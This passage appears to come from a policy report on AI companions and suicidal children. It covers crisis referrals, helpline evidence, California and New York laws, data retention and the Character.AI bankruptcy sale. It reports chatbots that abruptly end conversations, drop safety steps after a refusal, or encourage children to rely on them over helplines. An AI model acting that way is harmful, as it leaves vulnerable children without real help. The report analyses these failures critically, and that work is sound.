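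Two later projects build on the idea. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses if-then rules to respond to a person's reasons for avoiding crisis services. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* sets out a Dutch trial for people whose answers to an online self-test show severe suicidal thoughts. Neither project measures how many children contact a crisis line after a companion suggests it, and that figure is still missing.

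*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews 24 studies, including one that followed 376 callers to the American crisis line. Only 44% of those whom trained counsellors had referred to mental health care went on to use it. Callers' attitudes, the cost of care and its availability were all barriers. A company that expects most children to follow a chatbot's suggestion to seek help is therefore probably too optimistic.

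Warm handovers already exist in a few products for schools. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to AI Chatbots and Mental Health Support* describes Sonar, where teens text human coaches who use AI to help write their messages. When testers simulated a crisis, Sonar's staff quickly alerted the school and an emergency contact, and told the teen they were doing so. Another product, Alongside, is a chatbot that can bring in a school's own staff. This depends on the chatbot detecting that a child needs help, and it missed at least one message about suicidal thoughts.

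### What helplines achieve, and where they fall short

Helplines seem to calm people in the short term. Robert King and colleagues rated recordings of 100 suicidal young callers to Kids Help Line in Australia. By the end of the call, the callers were less suicidal and in a better state of mind. Gould and colleagues studied 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis centres and also found improvement during the call. They reached 380 of them again some weeks later, and their hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall. About 12% of those reached said the call had prevented them from harming or killing themselves.

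Neither study compared callers with similar people who didn't call, and some callers would have calmed down anyway. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review of research up to 2018, found this problem was widespread. Turning suicidal children away to create a comparison group would be unethical, so better evidence will probably have to come from comparing different kinds of help.

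A child referred to a helpline may not get through. In 2020, before 988 replaced its longer number, the American crisis line had the capacity to answer about 85% of calls but only 56% of texts and 30% of online chats. It has since expanded a great deal. Companion companies still have reason for caution, because a child who has been typing to a chatbot will probably prefer texting or online chat, where capacity was lowest, to a phone call.

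For years 988 matched callers to a centre by area code, so a girl who had moved from Ohio to Oregon and kept her phone number could reach someone who knew only Ohio's services. Federal rules from 2024 required mobile carriers to route calls by location instead. In July 2025 the government also ended 988's dedicated option for LGBTQ+ young people, so any companion that still told a gay teen to "press 3" was giving outdated instructions. Companies should regularly check each service, including its opening hours and languages, and show a second option in case the first doesn't answer.

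### Referrals that go wrong

Ending the conversation abruptly is a common failure. A boy might write that he wants to die, and the companion replies that it can't discuss this and closes the chat. Common Sense Media's testers saw some chatbots end the conversation and others tell the user to seek help without naming a service. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites one in which safety rules cut off supportive conversations at critical moments. In another, 88% of chatbots shut down as the user became more suicidal and then resumed the conversation, which exposes the user to both the rejection of a shutdown and the risks of continuing.

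A Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, would have required AI companions to interrupt some conversations. The companion would warn a user who made one credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others that a second within 72 hours would suspend the chat (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026). The suspension would last until a human moderator had reviewed the case, and the companion would show ways to reach 988 in the meantime. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in a Senate committee in June. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which runs a crisis line, sponsored the bill, and *Bill Analysis* (2026), by staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, recommended supporting it.

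The bill rightly guaranteed human review. But a teen who learns that mentioning self-harm again will freeze the chat has a good reason not to mention it. If the queue for moderators is long at 2 a.m., she might also wait hours without a reply. A better rule would require the review but let the companion keep talking within narrow limits until the moderator arrives.

A child who is given a crisis number for the wrong country may not try again. A companion app made in the US might tell a boy in Manchester to call 988, which isn't a British crisis line. He needs Childline on 0800 1111, or 999 in an emergency. The app can choose a number based on the phone's region, but this may be wrong if he is on holiday or using a privacy tool that hides his location, so it should also ask which country he is in.

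If a companion repeats the same referral after a child has said no, she learns that it is no longer responding to what she says. Putting a phone number in every reply may satisfy a company's checklist, but the child is likely to go quiet or change the subject. The opposite mistake is to drop the matter, as chatbots in SAFE-Teen often did when they skipped safety steps after a teen refused help.

The worst thing a companion can tell a girl who is nervous about calling is that she doesn't have to, because it will always be there and understands her better than a stranger would. This may comfort her that night, but it gives her a reason to rely on the product instead of calling. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent companions from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, or from discouraging children from telling an appropriate adult about a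 safety concern.

### A conversation with a girl who says no

Leah is 14 and has told an AI companion that she keeps thinking about killing herself. She has no plan, says she won't do anything tonight, and isn't afraid of anyone at home. The companion suggests texting 988, and she writes, "no. don't give me a number."

"OK, no number," the companion says. "What puts you off?" Leah says they would send the police. "They can send help if someone is in immediate danger, but most conversations don't need it," it says. "You could ask them about that before you tell them anything." She still doesn't want to, and she doesn't want her mum to know either, because her mum would cry and make it about herself.

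"Then maybe she isn't the person to start with," the companion says. "Is there anyone who wouldn't do that?" Leah mentions her cousin Tess, but quickly adds that she isn't telling Tess. The companion replies, "You don't have to tell her about this tonight. Would it help to talk to her about something else?" Leah says maybe, since Tess is usually up late playing a game. The companion suggests joining her, and asks what Leah would do if the thoughts got stronger. "wake my mum up i guess," she writes.

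"That's a good plan, even if she cries. Crisis lines are under Help if you change your mind, and I won't keep bringing them up. If it looks like you might act on this, our safety team will contact your mum, as we told you at the start. Next time you're here, can I ask how tonight went?" Leah says fine and goes to find Tess.

The companion stops pressing her to use the number but stays on the subject. It asks for her reason, as the Koko program did, and then looks for a small step she will accept, without using guilt to persuade her. She ends the evening with her cousin rather than with the app. The approach is weak because it relies on her telling the truth when she says she has no plan, so a reviewer should also read the conversation.

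### A seven-year-old with a toy

A seven-year-old boy tells his talking robot that he wants to be dead like his dog. Children usually learn between about five and seven that death is permanent, so he may mean that he misses the dog, but he may also mean it literally. The robot can't determine which, and a crisis line is of little use to a boy who has never made a phone call, so he needs an adult in the room with him.

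The toy can make a warm handover to a parent instead of a counsellor. It can say, "I'm glad you told me. That's something to tell a grown-up. Who's at home with you?" If the boy says his dad is, it can suggest that they go and find him together, since the boy can carry the toy. It should speak calmly and not question him about any self-harm plans. The company can send a message to the parent's phone, and the toy can keep the boy company until an adult presses a button to show they are there.

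If a child says that Dad hurts him, the toy should not send him to Dad. It can ask about another grown-up, such as Grandma or his teacher, while a member of the company's staff takes over. A toy maker that can't provide that staff shouldn't sell a toy that encourages children to confide in it. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) reports that California has gone further and temporarily banned making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, though toys that families already own will presumably keep working.

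### A teen whose parents are unsafe

With a 16-year-old whose mother's boyfriend hits him, the companion should change the order of the steps and ask early whether he can talk safely now and whether anyone reads his phone. Someone could find a text to a crisis line or overhear a call. He may be safer contacting someone while he is at school or a friend's house. The companion should also have practical details ready, such as the fact that calls to Childline don't appear on British phone bills.

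The trusted adult will probably be someone outside the home. The companion should explain that a teacher or school counsellor may have to report the violence, so that a report doesn't come as a shock. Some teens will then decide not to tell a teacher, and the companion can suggest a helpline where they can first ask anonymously what would happen if they did.

Adam's Law expressly allows companions to give children information about abuse and neglect, but one of its notification rules could expose a child to an abusive parent. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that knows from a child's conversations that he has seriously harmed himself must notify a parent "if practicable". The rule on imminent threats makes an exception when notice would put the child at risk of serious harm, but the rule on past self-harm does not. A company could argue that notifying a violent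 parent isn't practicable, but lawmakers should write the exception into the rule.

### Crisis protocols in California and New York

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has barred a company from letting a companion engage with users of any age unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details on its website. Adam's Law keeps these duties and replaces SB 243's separate rules for minors. Eichen and Leong point out that the definition of a companion probably covers some general chatbots too.

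New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, and a notice that refers the user to crisis services. The state's second law, which takes effect in January, prohibits chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves, among other prohibitions.

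| Law | Who can enforce it | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; a court order |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence, or $15,000 if intentional |
| | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual damages; a court order |
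| New York, 2025 law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day; a court order |
| New York, 2026 law | Attorney general | Up to $25,000; damages; shutting down the chatbot; destroying data |

The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025) gives the amounts for New York's first law and directs the money to a suicide prevention fund. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) gives the amounts for the second law, and the Associated Press reports that law's further remedies. New Yorkers will also be able to complain about chatbots through a public website.

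Families can therefore sue under California's laws, while New York's rely on the attorney general. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Adam's Law was the only bill it reviewed from the session that created a new right to sue. The right is limited, since a child who claims only emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. Private lawsuits can uncover failures that an attorney general would never hear about, but they usually come after a child has been hurt. A daily penalty can make a company adopt a missing protocol before a child is hurt.

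SB 243 and New York's 2025 law would both allow a fairly poor referral, because neither requires the helpline number to suit the user's country or the companion to respond to a refusal. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. If a companion shows the same number ten times to a girl who has said no, the company could report ten referrals. The state should also ask how many users tapped the link and, where the helpline can report it without identifying anyone, how many reached a person. Adam's Law comes closer to a good referral with its option of a direct connection to a crisis line when a threat is imminent.

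### Should a companion do more than refer?

The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, wants AI companions banned for minors. Its *Why Your Teen Shouldn’t Be Using AI Companions* advises teens in a crisis to leave the chat and talk to a trusted adult or a helpline with human staff. It argues that companions can't tell a bad day from a crisis and that their makers profit from dependence. On this view, every extra minute of sympathetic conversation delays real help and makes the companion seem more like a therapist.

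This is good advice for a teen but harder to turn into a rule for the software. A teen who leaves the chat to find her father has someone to talk to, but one whose companion shows her a phone number and goes silent may have nobody. In the survey by Spears and colleagues, 28% of suicidal teens had told no relative, friend or partner. A phone number was also unlikely to satisfy the people in the Koko trial who "just want to chat".

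Some evidence suggests that talking to software can help. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said without prompting that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students were adults who had chosen to use the app, and nobody verified their reports. In a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, depressive symptoms fell more in users than in people on a waiting list. But clinicians had helped to build Therabot, staff monitored the messages, and the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts. Neither study shows that an ordinary AI companion can safely support a suicidal child.

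Referral alone is easiest to justify when danger is close, because talking can use up time when someone could be reaching the child. It is harder to justify for a girl like Leah, who has no plan and will close the app if it offers only a phone number. For her, a short supportive conversation seems justified as long as it keeps directing her to people who can help. A company could test this by randomly assigning lower-risk children to receive either a referral alone or a referral with a brief supportive conversation, with clinicians monitoring both groups. The main outcome should be how many children talk to a person about their suicidal thoughts within a few days. If the supportive conversation leads fewer children to do so, the company should return to referral alone, even if children prefer the conversation.

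## Storing, sharing and deleting what a child has disclosed

Records of an alert or a referral can last for years, even if the event itself is over in an evening. Daniel, the 15-year-old whose mother received an alert, told one companion about a terrible night. By morning the company may hold six separate records of what he said, and each can reach the wrong people in a different way.

### Six records of one night

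The periods in this table are suggestions for an imaginary company, not legal limits.

| Record | Who can usually see it | How long safety requires it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Daniel, reviewers, some engineers, outside firms that host the data or the model | About 30 days | A leak would out him as gay |
| Inferred emotion | Software, and analysts if the label reaches the usage logs | Until the companion has replied | An advertiser could target his mood |
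| Risk flag | Detection software, reviewers | About 90 days after the last sign of danger | A mistaken flag could affect replies for months |
| Reviewer's note | Safety staff, auditors, lawyers | About a year | A court could read a hurried opinion as a diagnosis |
| Alert | His mother, safety staff, the phone or email company | About a year for the company's copy | The company can't recall a forwarded screenshot |
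| Companion's memory | Daniel, and anyone who uses his account | Until he deletes it | The companion could bring up that night in front of a friend |

Deleting one record may leave others in place. If Daniel deletes his chat, the reviewer's note may still quote the worst sentence in it. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and of keeping transcripts after parents asked it to delete the audio. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million to settle.

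Training can create a seventh copy. When a company trains a model on his chat, his words slightly change the numbers that make up the model. Nobody can look the words up there as they could in a database, but some text can still be recovered. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages that the language model GPT-2 had memorised, some containing people's names and contact details. Models memorise repeated text more readily, and children tell a companion the same story many times.

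Courts can demand any of these records. If Daniel's parents divorced, for example, a lawyer for one of them might ask for the chats. American courts generally protect what a patient tells a psychotherapist, but they have no established equivalent for what a child tells an AI companion. A court can also stop a company from deleting records. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. Until that duty ended in September, OpenAI couldn't follow its usual practice of erasing deleted chats within 30 days. A notice to children should therefore promise deletion "unless a court tells us to keep it".

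### A helpline, a therapy company and a toy dinosaur

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis. In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had shared data from those conversations with Loris, a company it had founded and partly owned, which used the data to develop customer service software. The charity said it had removed identifying details and that its terms disclosed the arrangement. Within days it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete the data it had received.

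Removing names reduced the danger to the people who had texted, but a story about one family can identify someone without a name. A person who has just texted a crisis line cannot be expected to read its terms carefully. The sharing also risked weakening the trust that leads people to text.

BetterHelp sells online therapy and ran a service for teens. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had promised to keep health information private, then passed email addresses and answers from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing but paid $7.8 million for refunds. The FTC's order banned it from sharing health data for advertising and required it to ask the recipients to delete what they had received.

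A company that shares only the email addresses of its therapy customers still reveals that those people sought therapy. AI companion companies can make the same mistake without sharing any chats. If the page that displays a crisis line contains an advertiser's tracking code, the advertiser may learn which children saw it.

In January 2026 *Wired* reported that the toy maker Bondu had exposed children's conversations with its talking plush dinosaur. The security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis had opened the toy's web portal with an ordinary Google account and found more than 50,000 chat transcripts, along with children's names and birth dates. Bondu took the portal down within minutes of hearing from them, restored it the next day with proper login checks, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had looked at the data.

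The portal held nearly every conversation children had had with the toys, except those that parents or staff had deleted by hand. Automatic deletion after 30 days wouldn't have fixed the login, but the portal would have held far fewer conversations.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reported that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' fear of litigation. Adams also told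 the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, but not the chats. That left the app, the brand, the AI models and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts for another buyer.

If a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data, American bankruptcy law generally lets it sell the data only after the court has heard from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser. Character Technologies argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't insist on one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

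The court later ordered the appointment at the states' urging, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's Department of Justice in *Keeping Kids Safe*. On 18 November the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites North Carolina's attorney general as saying that Thomson will identify privacy problems and propose protections in reports to the court before any sale. She can only advise, so the judge will decide whether to adopt the protections.

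By then the company had chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered $10 million in cash, would take on certain liabilities, and would collect $350,000 if the company sold to someone else. The cash was for the app, brand and models as well as the chats, and came to less than 50 cents per American account.

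*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states had set nine conditions for any sale and that the company's template contract contained none of them. In the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, Character Technologies made promises about users' consent, age checks and minors. But *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that those promises expired when the sale closed, and that the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order that moved the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".

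The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to the plan in late November. They complained that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data without telling users or the court. Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. Each chat also came with the user's profile, IP address and any risk score the company had given them, even though the score was meant to protect children.

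The attorneys general asked the court to reject the bid's terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as reprinted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. The attorneys general, however, argue that privacy statutes still bind a bankrupt company. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge let the bid open the auction on condition that the company name the investor behind it, the New York firm Octave Advisors.

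The company announced on 2 December, the day after the scheduled auction date, that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. It also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) notes that the company's first proposal had included children's data and that the states had challenged this.

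In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says the data is moving with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. This is a fair point, since some users become very distressed when a companion disappears. It would be more persuasive if the buyer had accepted limits on what else it can do with the data.

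The sale was not final on 5 December. Judge Shannon had scheduled hearings for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close the deal around the end of the month.

### Children's chats that may still change hands

Leaving the accounts of under-18s out of the sale is an improvement, but it doesn't exclude children who gave a false age. If the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors are only two-thirds of all children's accounts, in line with what Ofcom found among British children, about a million more children's accounts are in the part for sale. This is a rough guess, because Character.AI's child users differ from the children in Ofcom's findings and the company has used some age checks.

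Some users are now adults, and a 19-year-old's account may contain everything she wrote at 15. The attorneys general asked the court to protect chats that users "created when they were minors", which would include hers. The company's announcement refers only to accounts of users under 18, so her chats may well go to the buyer unless the judge adds a condition. The announcement also does not commit the company to deleting the children's data that is left out of the sale.

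The sale also includes the AI models. Jones points out that the company says it trains its models on users' interactions, and that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. The company apparently has much of this information, because it told the proposed buyer that it keeps records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

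### Collecting less and keeping it apart

The surest protection is for the company never to receive the child's words. A phone, or an expensive enough toy, can run a small language model itself. But small models are usually worse at picking up hints, and no reviewer can read a conversation that stays on the device. The record is also within reach of anyone holding the device, including a parent the child may be afraid of.

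A mixed design would run the companion and the classifier on the device and send a conversation to the company only if the classifier flagged it. In the earlier example of one million teens, the classifier flagged 11,335 in a week, so the company would have received nothing from almost 99% of them. But the classifier would have to work as well on a phone as on a server, and the company could not find the cases the classifier had missed.

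A company that keeps a child's words can store safety records in a separate database, with its own access list and a log of everyone who opens it. Daniel's entry might include the date, the level of danger, one sentence in his own words and how the company responded, but it doesn't need his boyfriend's name. Product and marketing staff would have no access, and the company could leave the database out of a sale. Character.AI's risk scores, by contrast, were attached to the profiles offered for sale.

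Separation costs money and can make the companion less tactful. Without a record of last night, it may greet Daniel with a joke. The safety database could send it one instruction, such as "be gentle and ask how he is", without the reason.

The simplest rule on other uses is that nobody may use a child's disclosure for advertising, product research or training. This would mainly hurt safety. Real disclosures would make better training material for a self-harm classifier than messages invented by clinicians or other models, and a classifier that is never retrained on its mistakes will keep making them. A company could make a narrow exception for improving detection if the child has separately agreed (and a parent has too, where the law requires it), an independent ethics board has approved the work, and the data can't leave the safety team. Crisis Text Line's arrangement with Loris is a good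 reason to define "safety" narrowly, since work that starts out helping people can become commercial.

Privacy rules already limit how long companies can store personal data. The FTC's amended children's privacy rule forbids companies from keeping the personal information of children under 13 indefinitely, and requires a written policy for when they will delete it. The GDPR lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it, and gives people a right to have their data erased, especially data collected from them as children. Neither sets a fixed time limit, so a company can keep data for quite a long time if it can justify doing so.

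Parents' rights over a younger child's records can conflict with the child's safety. A father could ask to see or delete records in which his ten-year-old says that he hits her. The company should report the abuse to child protection before it responds to him, and get legal advice on what it may withhold.

### Deletion that reaches a trained model

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete models and algorithms it had built with biometric information from users' photos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models or algorithms built with data its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13. Jones proposes the same remedy for Character.AI if it obtained its data unlawfully.

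That remedy is far more expensive for a company whose whole product is a language model. To remove one child's influence exactly, the company must retrain the model without her chats, and no company will do that for every deletion request. A method published in 2021 by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduces the work by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that only one model needs retraining after a deletion. But the combined system can be less accurate, and the method is hard to apply to a single very large model. Other techniques adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the text, though it is difficult to prove that no trace of the text remains.

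Leaving children's chats out of training is much easier than removing them from a trained model later. If a company uses them anyway, it should confine them to a small add-on model that it can throw away and rebuild every few months. Parents and regulators should be wary of a promise to "delete your data" that covers only the database and not the models trained on the chats.

### Terms that bind a buyer

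Bankruptcy judges have dealt with children's data before. Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney, had promised never to share customers' information, which included children's names and birth dates. When Toysmart collapsed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, and the FTC sued. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress created the ombudsman's role in 2005.

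A more recent comparison is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which sold its business in 2025 for $305 million to a non-profit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. She pledged extra privacy protections, and the buyer promised to honour the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia accepted the deal while others still objected, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). The ombudsman's recommendations had included opt-in consent, according to the contents list of the court's opinion in *23andMe Holding Co* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2025), but the company completed the sale without asking each customer to opt in.

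An opt-in would suit children's disclosures better than an opt-out. Someone who confided in a companion at 14 may have forgotten the account and would never see an email about deleting it. Under an opt-in, the seller would delete her chats instead of passing them to the buyer.

While it is still solvent, a companion company can state in its privacy policy that it will delete children's chats and safety records before any sale, and that a buyer of the rest must accept the same policy and pass it on to any later buyer. These terms will lower the sale price, so creditors may object, and a court might not enforce all of them. But if the promise is clear, the company could not argue that its policy already permits the transfer.

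### Deleting early without losing the pattern

Deleting a child's disclosures quickly protects her from leaks, lawsuits and buyers, but it can also hide danger. Suppose a girl writes on the 1st, 11th and 21st of the month that she wishes she wouldn't wake up, and the company sends a case to a reviewer after three such mentions within 30 days. If the company deletes everything after a week, each mention looks like the first. If it keeps full transcripts for a month, it can see all three, but it also holds everything she wrote about her friends and her body. Keeping only a dated line for each mention in the safety database would let the company see the pattern without storing her other messages.

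This doesn't help children the system never flagged, because they have no safety record. In the example of one million teens, the classifier missed 150 of the 1,500 in danger. That is about one in 6,600 of the roughly 988,700 unflagged teens, so clinicians reading at random would have to go through around 66,000 teens' conversations to find ten of them. A more practical audit would focus on conversations that scored just below the cut-off. Clinicians could read these within the 30 days, record what the software missed, and let the transcripts expire on schedule. They would still miss hints that scored close to zero. For those, tests with simulated teens are probably the best substitute.

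Some failures come to light only months later, after a child has died or a family has found a lawyer. The Raines' allegations depend heavily on their son's chats with ChatGPT, and so does part of OpenAI's defence. If the chats had been deleted after 30 days, a court would have little evidence to test either account. Early deletion can therefore benefit a careless company. Britain has begun to address this by letting Ofcom order online services to preserve data about a child who has died, to help a coroner's investigation, though an order cannot recover data that a service has already deleted.

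One compromise is to encrypt transcripts of flagged conversations, keep them for a year and give the key to an independent custodian. The custodian would unlock a transcript only for an inquiry into a death or serious injury, an approved audit, a request from the young person or a court order. The company would pay for this and lose easy access to its own files, and a court could still demand them. If the company went bankrupt, the custodian could destroy the key, unless a court had ordered it to wait. Destroying the key would make the files unreadable to everyone, including whoever bought the company's assets.
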